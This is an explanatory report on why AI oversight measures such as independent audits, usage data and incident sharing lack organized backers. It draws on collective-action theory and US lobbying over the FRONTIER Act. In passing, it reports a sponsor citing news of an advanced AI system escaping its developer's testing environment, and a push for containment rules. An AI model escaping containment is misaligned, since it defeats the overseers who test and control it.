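# AI safety measures that no organized interest group has reason to champion

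## Why can a useful safety measure have no organized backer?

An orphan measure is a policy that no firm, industry or advocacy group has enough reason to put its money and influence behind. Most people would gain a little from it, while the burden would fall on a few who know they would bear it. Several proposals for overseeing AI companies seem to be in this position, including independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory figures on how much people use AI and for what, and the sharing of reports about things that went wrong. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have argued about when an interest spread thinly across many people finds a champion. Their answers can help determine whether each AI measure really lacks a backer.

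### The three measures

Independent verification means that a body other than the developer checks the developer's safety claims. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these developers by the amount of computation used in training, often more than 10^26 operations. Suppose such a company reports that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A verifier would get access to the model, run its own tests and report whether the claim holds. Independence is partly financial, because a verifier that the developer picks, pays and can drop has a reason to be lenient. One proposed form is the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Everyone who relies on the claim would benefit from verification, but developers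 would bear much of the burden through staff time, delays and the risk of an embarrassing finding.

Exposure data show who uses an AI system, how often and for what. They supply the denominator that turns a count of harms into a rate, as miles driven do for road deaths. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbots in January and 100 in June. If people asked chatbots one million medical questions in January and three million in June, the rate of reports fell by a third, from 50 per million to about 33. If they asked one million in both months, the rate doubled. The regulator cannot tell which happened without the usage figures, which the developers hold.

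Incident reporting means telling an authority about a harm, a near miss or a security breach. Incident sharing means passing that information to other developers, researchers or the public so that they can learn from it. A country can require reporting and still have no sharing if the authority keeps the reports to itself. Sharing may bring bad press and perhaps a lawsuit for the company that had the incident, while its competitors learn from the incident without taking those risks.

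### Olson's condition

All three measures would produce something close to what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. People have long known that it is hard to get anyone to pay for such goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds the reasoning in Plato and, more clearly, in David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

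In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson attacked two assumptions that political scientists held for much of the twentieth century: that people with a shared interest would form a group, and that policy was roughly the sum of the groups' pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the error as a fallacy of composition. Theorists inferred that because a group would gain on balance from acting together, each member would gain from doing its part.

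Olson's condition for action takes only a line of algebra. Call the group's total gain V, the cost of obtaining it C, and one member's fraction of the gain F. A member that pays for everything itself receives F × V and spends C. It comes out ahead only if F × V > C, or equivalently

F > C / V.

A member acts alone only if its share of the group's gain is worth more than the campaign costs.

Suppose a safety measure is worth $2 billion to a country as a whole, and a $10 million campaign would get it adopted. The campaign's cost is 0.5% of the measure's value (C / V). The largest beneficiary, say an insurance company, would get 0.2% of the gain, or $4 million. It would lose $6 million by running the campaign, and anyone else would lose more. So nobody runs it, even though the gain is 200 times the cost.

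These figures assume that the campaign succeeds, but real campaigns often fail. If this one had a one-in-four chance of success, the expected gain would drop to $500 million and the threshold would rise to 2%, ten times the insurer's share. A firm that would have to comply with the measure must also subtract its compliance costs from its gain before comparing that gain with the cost of a campaign.

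Larger beneficiaries could pool their money. Three firms with 0.2% each would together gain $12 million, $2 million more than the campaign costs. But they would have to find one another, agree on shares and keep to the agreement, and if doing so costs more than $2 million, there will be no campaign. Olson called a group like this "intermediate" because no member has enough at stake to act alone, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing. He thought such a group might or might not get what it wants. If one member would gain more than the whole campaign costs, the group is "privileged" and will probably succeed. A "latent" group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Olson expected such a group to do nothing unless its members were compelled to contribute or received some private reward for joining.

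The private rewards can be mundane. Olson attributed the growth of the American Farm Bureau Federation, from 163,000 members in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947, mainly to technical help from government agents and to insurance and cooperatives that favoured members. The Farm Bureau's lobbying strength was a by-product of these services. Such a group is already organized, so it could take up a new cause with little extra effort. Existing unions, consumer groups and professional bodies could do this for AI safety measures, but the measures would have to compete with everything else each group wants.

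Those who would pay for the measure have a stronger incentive to organize than those who would benefit. Suppose five developers would each spend $40 million to comply with the hypothetical measure. Its $2 billion benefit would still far exceed its $200 million total cost, but any one of the five could finance a $10 million campaign against it and, if the campaign succeeded, come out $30 million ahead. Because a single developer would gain even if it funded the whole campaign, the opponents are a privileged group, whereas the beneficiaries are a latent one.

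### Who pays, who gains, and who notices

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, built a typology on this kind of asymmetry in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to the summary in *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), he classified policies by whether their benefits go to a few or to many and whether their costs fall on a few or on many, and found a different style of politics in each of the four combinations. The table gives his names for these styles, with examples from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for politics students at Princeton.

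| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest group politics: unions against employers over safety at work | Client politics: price supports for sugar growers |
| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes | Majoritarian politics: defence against asteroids |

The typical orphan measure belongs under entrepreneurial politics, with diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. Wilson's label refers to the person who makes such a policy possible anyway, a politician, official or campaigner who takes up the cause of people unable to organize themselves. In an orphan's case this entrepreneur is missing. (A measure that costs the developers very little might slip into the majoritarian cell, where there is nobody to fight it and still nobody to push it.)

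Entrepreneurs sometimes take up the cause of a group they don't belong to. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, worked for the poor and for unions without belonging to either group, and benefited if they voted to keep him in office. Officials can do this too. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes how the US Department of Education, under Arne Duncan, restricted student loans to colleges whose students graduated and found work. No pressure group had started the idea, and the for-profit colleges fought it hard. Still, according to the chapter, a proposal usually fails when only its opponents are organized.

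Nobody has measured well how often useful safety measures lack an organized backer. The chapter ranks the four kinds of politics by their odds of producing a law but adds that the ranking rests on no actual data. The best evidence it offers is a 2014 study by Paul Burstein, who drew a random sample of policy proposals before the US Congress of 1989–90 and looked for public advocacy on each. Most of the proposals failed, and many had no visible advocacy. Burstein relied on newspapers and similar public accounts, so he would have missed quiet lobbying. Still, his results show that proposals often lack a visible champion, so the lack of one reveals little about an AI bill. A search for the bill's backers has to go beyond the press.

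Wilson's scheme is particularly hard to apply to AI because it depends on knowing who will bear the costs and who will benefit. DeLong relays a question from the law professor Peter Schuck about what happens in the common situation where no one knows this. People who will suffer from a future AI failure cannot organize as its victims, because nobody can yet say who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same observation about the future victims of gun violence. The chapter also argues that the spread of costs and benefits is partly a result of politics, since legislators can redraw a bill to create winners. It therefore sorts policies by whether each side is organized, rather than by Wilson's spread of costs and benefits. This is the better way to sort measures that are still being designed, because one can observe organization but only guess at the eventual benefits.

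In *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991), Peter May, a political scientist at the University of Washington, distinguished policies with publics from policies without publics. He treated them as two ends of a continuum and argued that the two political environments pose different problems for design, implementation and learning from experience. His usual example of a policy without a public was earthquake policy. *Addressing public risks* (1991) discusses a danger that people know of in a general way but are mostly indifferent to, and describes how federal policy tried to get around that indifference by building local governments' commitment. Lecture slides by Thomas Birkland on MIT OpenCourseWare extend the idea to natural disasters in general and add that a policy without a public depends on technical experts to move it forward.

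May's idea covers cases that Olson's model leaves out, where hardly anyone has worked out what they stand to gain. Olson assumes that people know this and still decline to contribute. Even if most people say in a survey that they worry about AI, there may be no public, in May's sense, for a rule about usage statistics. Such measures also rely on experts, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that the rules would bind.

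### Two ways to be an orphan

People in AI policy already use the word "orphan", often to mean something else. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a catalogue of eleven "orphaned policies". He thought they were orphaned because too few people worked on advocacy. By his estimate, the AI safety field had at least three researchers for every advocate, so it produced far more proposals than anyone carried to the officials who could enact them. The eleven included a promise by AI companies to give away most of any enormous future profits (a "windfall clause"), visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance, the monitoring of large computing clusters and an international crisis hotline. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in adequate detail, and he wanted researchers to write actual bills and charters.

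A measure is an orphan in Green-Lowe's sense when nobody happens to be advocating it, and in the structural sense when nobody has reason to. His own list includes measures that are orphans only in the first sense. Insurance companies would sell the policies that an insurance mandate requires, technology employers would like more visas, and research groups would like the grants that another of his proposals would set aside for safety work. These potential beneficiaries would each gain a lot, and a few good advocates might well find them. The windfall clause has no such concentrated beneficiary, since shareholders would pay for it and the benefits would be spread across humanity.

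None of the three measures here appears in the catalogue under its own name, though some entries come close. One entry would guarantee outside researchers access to models, and another would score companies on whether they follow the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. A reader who asked whether transparency requirements were orphans too was told that three bills in Congress already dealt with them. The bills show only that someone has worked on the requirements. A bill needs a sponsor and some drafting, but it can exist for years without any organization treating its passage as a priority.

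The two meanings lead to different predictions. If the problem is a shortage of advocates, a measure should advance once someone drafts it well and promotes it to legislators. If the problem is structural, well-drafted bills will keep stalling, or will pass only after losing their costly parts.

One might object that no measure is an orphan in the structural sense as long as donors pay people to campaign for AI safety. Olson acknowledged that his theory was not at all sufficient for philanthropic lobbies, by which he meant groups that speak for someone other than their own supporters, and many AI safety organizations fit that description. A measure can therefore have a commercial constituency, which gains money from it, or an advocacy constituency, whose cause it advances. It is a structural orphan only if both are absent or too weak to matter, and the evidence gathered by Olson's successors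 suggests that this is harder to show than it sounds.

### Diffuse interests sometimes win

*Strength in Numbers* (2012), by Gunnar Trumbull of Harvard Business School, is the most direct challenge to Olson. It uses case studies from several countries, on retailing, consumer credit, medicines and farming, to argue that weak interests quite often win. Industry had less power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States than people commonly think. In Trumbull's account, a diffuse group's main difficulty is gaining legitimacy, and organization matters less. The group has to persuade legislators that its aims deserve more respect than industry's. It does this through what he calls a legitimacy coalition, an unlikely alliance of activists, regulators and part of industry around a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm or wider access to goods. Resilience's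 *The logic of collective action* (2013) reports that the book led Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution to seriously consider whether Olson had been wrong, or whether history had at least weakened his argument.

Case studies can show that diffuse interests win, but they are much worse at showing how often. Even if such interests win "quite often", there may be many other measures that nobody studied because nothing happened. The mechanism also departs less from Olson than it first appears, since a legitimacy coalition includes industry and regulators, who are already organized. Trumbull does change where one should look for backers. A safety measure with no lobby of its own may still get through if some developers, officials and campaigners can each find a use for it, even for unrelated reasons.

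*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, raises a theoretical challenge as well. In its model, groups compete with each other, and each extra unit of lobbying burdens a member more than the last. If the burden rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups are more effective than smaller ones, even if the prize is entirely private, because they can spread the effort over more people. For example, if effort e imposes a burden of e², one person who supplies 100 units bears a burden of 10,000, while a hundred people who supply one unit each bear a total of 100. If the burden rises less steeply, larger groups are still more effective when the prize is public enough, and safety is almost entirely public.

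The assumption about costs seems right for letters, phone calls and evenings at meetings. It fits money less well, since a company can hire its second lobbyist for about the price of the first. The members of the large group must also care enough to contribute their one unit each. Esteban and Ray's result is therefore encouraging for measures that many people already care about, such as those on children's safety, and rather less so for the kind May described.

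According to a Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues, business groups had more money and more lobbyists than citizens' groups, but these resources had little relation to policy outcomes. Interests seldom lobbied alone, and firms often stood on opposite sides. This is evidence against the simple view that the AI industry wins because it outspends its critics. It is less relevant to measures that no group backs, because Baumgartner's team found its issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, which excluded any issue without a lobbyist.

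If coalitions need support from part of the industry, it matters whether the industry is divided and how long it stays divided. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, applies Olson's work to this question. He argues that policymakers need time to learn what an AI rule should contain, and that during this time the industry grows into an interest group strong enough to block or distort the rule. In his analysis, an industry's political strength comes from the votes it can deliver, which depend on its numbers, public message, money and geographical spread. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. His argument implies that any account of who lobbies on AI can become outdated, and that a measure with a few lukewarm supporters may do worse later even if they continue to support it. Callander also expects early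 entrants to lobby for standards that suit their own approach and hold back their rivals. By that reasoning, a developer could become a real commercial backer of verification, for motives that have little to do with safety.

### Should some orphans stay orphans?

One reader who replied to Green-Lowe thought the backlog was healthy. The reader argued that a good process discards ideas at every stage, because a few policies probably matter far more than the rest and some that look promising turn out to be harmful or impractical. The reader rated only three of the eleven ideas as robustly good and worth priority: the crisis hotline, the monitoring of computing power, and a waiver that would let companies discuss safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution. The reader considered the windfall clause good but not urgent, and was pessimistic about industry standards because they could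 easily create a false sense of security. Green-Lowe agreed that ideas needed filtering, but thought the field had no process for comparing them, choosing a few and writing them up.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that legislatures should pass very few laws for new technologies. He too draws on Olson, reasoning that organized interests shape legislation and that large technology companies are the best organized in this field, so rules meant to constrain them will tend to protect them from competition. He would rely on existing general law, such as liability for harm, contract and the prohibition of fraud.

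The lack of a lobby is not evidence against a measure, and Dickinson's own account of how organized interests distort legislation supports this. In the earlier example, a campaign costs $10 million, and nobody will pay for one to promote a safety measure worth $2 billion. A rule that would bring a single firm $16 million and cost its hundred thousand customers $1,000 each, or $100 million in total, does get a campaign. The firm comes out $6 million ahead, and no customer will spend much to save $1,000. Interest-group politics lets the harmful rule through and stops the useful measure. It selects proposals by how concentrated their gains are, which has no reliable connection with how large the gains are or who else loses.

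The objection is still right that having no organized backer is not evidence for a measure either. Verification could become mere paperwork, usage data could expose people's private conversations, and an attacker could learn something from a shared incident report. Someone has to judge the design of each on its merits. But Dickinson's preference for general law is not enough reason to reject the three measures, because liability works only when somebody can find out what happened. An injured person who sues needs to know whether the developer had seen the same failure before and how common it is, and incident reports and exposure data would help show both.

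### A test for a missing backer

Whether a measure is a structural orphan then comes down to three questions.

1. Does any firm gain more than a campaign costs? This is Olson's condition, with the firm's compliance costs taken off and some allowance for the chance of failure. The candidates include companies that would sell the service a measure requires, insurers, and developers who expect the rule to hurt a rival more than themselves. A yes means that the measure has a possible commercial constituency, whether or not the firm has started to lobby.

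2. Does any group rank the measure among its top demands? Endorsements cost almost nothing, and a group with forty policy positions will fight for perhaps three or four. Better evidence is what its lobbyists spend their time on, what it asks for first in testimony, and which bills it counts when it scores legislators.

3. Does that support survive when the measure can be traded for something else? Legislation moves by bargaining. A company may accept outside checks in return for protection from lawsuits, or a group may give up a reporting rule to keep federal law from overriding the state laws it cares about more. The bargaining record shows what each side gave up first.

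A measure that gets a no on the first two questions has no organized backer, and more advocates would help it only if someone paid them for reasons outside Olson's theory. A measure that gets a yes but fails the third question has backers who will support it in public, but they may themselves propose dropping it when the sponsor needs a concession.

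## Who lobbies on AI, and what do they ask for?

Since mid-2025, organized groups in US AI policy have fought mainly over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. The industry wants preemption, and many safety, child-protection and labour groups oppose it. Members of Congress have tried to settle the dispute by pairing preemption with independent audits and incident reports. These attempts show how the groups respond when getting federal oversight means giving up something else.

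### The industry and its money

A company that sells the same model in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Federal preemption of state laws on AI development is therefore the industry's "long-standing ask", as the policy writer Anton Leicht puts it in *The Flood* (2026). The White House largely agrees. It wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, Biometric Update reported in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

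Developers have tolerated some state rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills up to June 2026. It found that the strictest had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Measures that would make developers do something new have been less likely to pass.

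Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so much of Meta's spending is unrelated to AI.

The sums spent on elections are larger. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs, which collect money to influence elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its main rival, the Public First network, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. The industry is therefore split, as Baumgartner's findings on lobbying would suggest, and part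 of it now funds the safety side's campaigns.

The two networks opposed each other in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a candidate, had written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, and Public First spent money to elect him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won.

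Leicht thinks the contest did wider damage. By his account, congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position on AI, since any position may attract a well-funded opponent. This would hurt obscure measures more than well-known ones, because a senator might risk an expensive race over children's safety but probably not over usage statistics. Leicht expects far more of this money soon, because employees of AI companies, many of whom care about safety, will become rich when the companies go public. He worries that only a handful of organizations are ready to receive it.

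### The groups that want rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the most prominent safety group in these fights. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads it, and it has ties to Public First. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news article that credits Forbes for the list, the top priorities of ARI and similar groups include:

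- protecting children from dangerous models
- preventing AI from making crime worse
- guarding against threats to national security
- getting ahead of long-term risks from frontier models.

Audits, usage data and incident reports might help prevent any of these harms, but a group can try to prevent each one by other means, such as a ban on a particular product.

Child-safety groups have worked mostly through state legislatures, several of which have passed laws on chatbots that talk to children. In 2026, unions and consumer advocates joined them in opposing a federal override of state laws. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair-competition laws. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Better measurement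 of those models would not achieve this.

### The bargain of June 2026

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when they proposed a moratorium and offered almost nothing in return. A broad alliance formed to defeat it. Republicans later dropped a similar provision from the annual defence bill.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a different bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June 2026 the two, with two more members from each party, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce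 a bill.

Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would run the system. Its authorized budget would be $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

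In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because the draft would turn their main requirements into national ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States would keep their laws on how people use and deploy AI, and general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability.

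| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, summer 2025 | All laws aimed specifically at AI | Essentially nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits and a larger CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preemption with no end date | Similar duties, plus a way for the government to halt a deployment |

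### Why the safety groups refused

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Part of his argument was that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

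Bullock gives the fullest legal version of the objection. He considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but thinks enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good. The problem is the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses, so nobody knows exactly how far it reaches. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, regardless of which activity the law names.

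Bullock points to a Supreme Court case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had instead banned the sale of certain meat. The Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, if a state ordered companies to keep their chatbots from harming children, and a company could obey only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development and is therefore void. He thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on chatbots and children.

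He worried more about preemption blocking future state laws than existing ones. States have passed AI safety laws far more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to pass stricter ones as the risks become harder to deny. Preemption would block those laws from 2027 through 2029, when they might matter most. The three-year limit is less reassuring than it seems if AI advances as quickly in those years as it has recently.

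Leicht, who says he liked the draft, believes the safety groups made two bets. First, they expect better offers as states pass more laws and the public pays more attention, so they want to block weak deals early. Second, they have committed to the alliance that beat the moratorium, which includes child-safety groups, unions and populists from both parties. Most of these allies would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier models. Leicht doesn't call either bet unreasonable, but he objects that nearly every established safety group made both, leaving nobody to argue for the deal.

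Leicht also objects to the advertisements ARI ran in Massachusetts against preemption. They were addressed to Trahan, and by his account they left out the safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Trahan was acting as one of Wilson's entrepreneurs, and the best-known group on her side of the issue ran ads against her. Other members of Congress may conclude that it is safer to leave AI oversight alone. Still, Leicht concedes that the draft was very unlikely to pass, so the groups may have given up very little.

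### How the groups rank oversight

Safety groups could value audits and incident reports highly and still refuse the draft. They already had versions of both from the states. California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed an audit requirement. The draft offered a stronger federal version but required all fifty states to give up their freedom to go further.

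Bullock's prediction supports this reading. He believes an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had overridden only the three state frontier safety laws and replaced state reporting and audit duties with federal ones. He thinks child-safety advocates might have done the same. If he is right, the obstacle was the breadth of the preemption. But his view is an informed guess, since nobody has offered these groups that deal.

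The episode does show ARI's priorities. Roll Call reported on the day the draft came out that ARI had started its advertisements earlier that week, so ARI was campaigning against preemption before the public could read what Congress would give in return. Bullock explains that a politician might expect this because state laws on children's safety have powerful supporters, and the draft asked them to accept a loss in exchange for frontier safety rules that did nothing for children.

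Federal audits and incident reports did badly on the third question in the test for a missing backer. Their supporters, some of them sincere and well funded, would not give up state authority to get them. This differs from proposing to drop a measure to save something else, but the immediate result for federal law was the same. The groups did protect the state versions, which might have disappeared if the federal system had worked poorly.

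### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 the same six members introduced a narrower bill developed from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. The bill sets national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, linked the bill to that week's news that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment.

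The sponsors had made the oversight tougher. In a statement published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall, director of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, praised the revision for closing gaps, tightening deadlines and adding "new teeth". However, the sponsors had also removed the three-year limit on preemption.

ARI's response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), was milder than in June. ARI objected that preemption with no end date would permanently restrict the states. It also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the risks, though it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. ARI had bought advertisements against the earlier draft but was now asking for amendments. It is hard to say whether the change came from the stronger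 oversight, the July incident or a wish to stay in the negotiations.

The House then referred the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, had hoped for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

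On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. So the sponsors were still rewriting the bill six weeks before the end of the Congress on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. House Democrats disliked the June bargain, so they may demand narrower preemption or more oversight. But a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants preemption. The two sides will probably have to trade again, and the trade will likely include audits and incident reports.

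### Voters approve, but rarely decide on it

In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. But a politician cannot tell from this figure how many of those people would change their vote over the issue.

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) argues that very few voters prioritize AI safety. People support safety rules when pollsters ask about them, but AI safety doesn't appear when they rank the issues they care about. Arguments against regulation gain strength by appealing to issues that voters do rank highly, such as economic growth. AI became more prominent after he wrote this, but the 2026 midterms give little reason to revise his judgement. According to Smith, AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns.

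A bill can sometimes pass despite weak public interest. Leicht describes what political commentators call "Secret Congress", in which both parties quietly pass a bill because hardly anyone is paying attention. This works only when the policy requires little money and little political sacrifice. Otherwise, one party has a reason to turn it into a public fight. He thought most safety proposals demanded too much for this route. A modest reporting rule might qualify if its sponsors kept it separate from preemption, which has made every bill involving it controversial.

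### What groups tell the regulators

Lobbyists also try to influence federal agencies, which often ask for public comments before they write rules or guidance. Industry might gain an advantage by flooding officials with technical material that only it can produce, a danger scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on comments about AI. The researchers gathered 40 requests for comment from ten agencies, keeping only those that had led to some government response. After they removed short comments, near-copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

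The middle column below applies the study's ratios to its estimate of about four citations in a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations in a typical-length comment | What it tends to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | Research articles, at about eight times the business rate |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | Every kind of source, at two to three times the business rate |
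| Government bodies | 8.6 | Research articles and official documents |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | Laws and official documents |
| Businesses | 4.0 | Mostly websites |
| Individuals | 2.5 | Less of everything |

Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they did not submit large amounts of research. Trade associations supplied much more legal material than individual firms did, which suggests a division of labour between them. Some commenters frequently cited their own work. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations, and they included civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

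These results are evidence against information capture through public comments, but companies can influence an agency in other ways, including private meetings. The data do not support Tran and colleagues' description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options officials consider. The study counted sources without recording which policy each comment favoured, and a group can cite fifty studies in support of a single demand. It also could not measure whether the citations influenced any agency.

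The sample has the same gap as Baumgartner's study of lobbying when it comes to measures without a lobby. It includes only subjects on which an agency had asked for comments and later responded. If no official asks whether developers should publish usage figures, a university with excellent evidence on the question has no docket to submit it to.

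## Who wants independent verification of AI developers?

Independent verification of AI developers now has backers. Anthropic called for compulsory outside testing in June 2026, and in July Illinois became the first state to make large developers hire an auditor every year. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, under which the state will designate private bodies to assess AI systems. OpenAI endorsed the bill the same day. But both laws let the developer choose and pay its verifier, and California's does not require any developer to use one.

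### How verification would work

Most of the proposals grew out of "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in which AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by governments. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts the history. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Government sets the safety goals, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to check whether developers meet them. The rationale is that officials understand frontier models less well than the developers do, and that technical rules written into law soon go out of date.

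The most detailed version is in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that its sponsors are still rewriting. Its strictest tier covers "very large" developers, which have taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Under the bill's July text, verification would go like this:

1. Congress sets the goal, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the detailed rules.
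2. A would-be IVO applies for a licence and submits the tests and measures it plans to use. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
3. The developer picks a licensed IVO and hires it.
4. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, including for models that it uses only internally. It may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO must report any serious limit on what it could see.
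5. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot hold it back. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.
6. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weaknesses, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the plan is good enough.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Developers in this tier can be fined up to $1 million a day if they hire no IVO, refuse it access, mislead the government or fail to respond to a report, but not for a bad report alone.

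How much a verifier can establish depends on its access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organizationally out of reach for now, so even a well-designed law would at first provide only fairly modest assurance.

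### What the laws require

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether the promises were good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to test, before release, whether each model can help people make biological weapons. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test. An adequacy assessor also checks whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. A developer with a weak plan can pass a compliance audit by following the plan.

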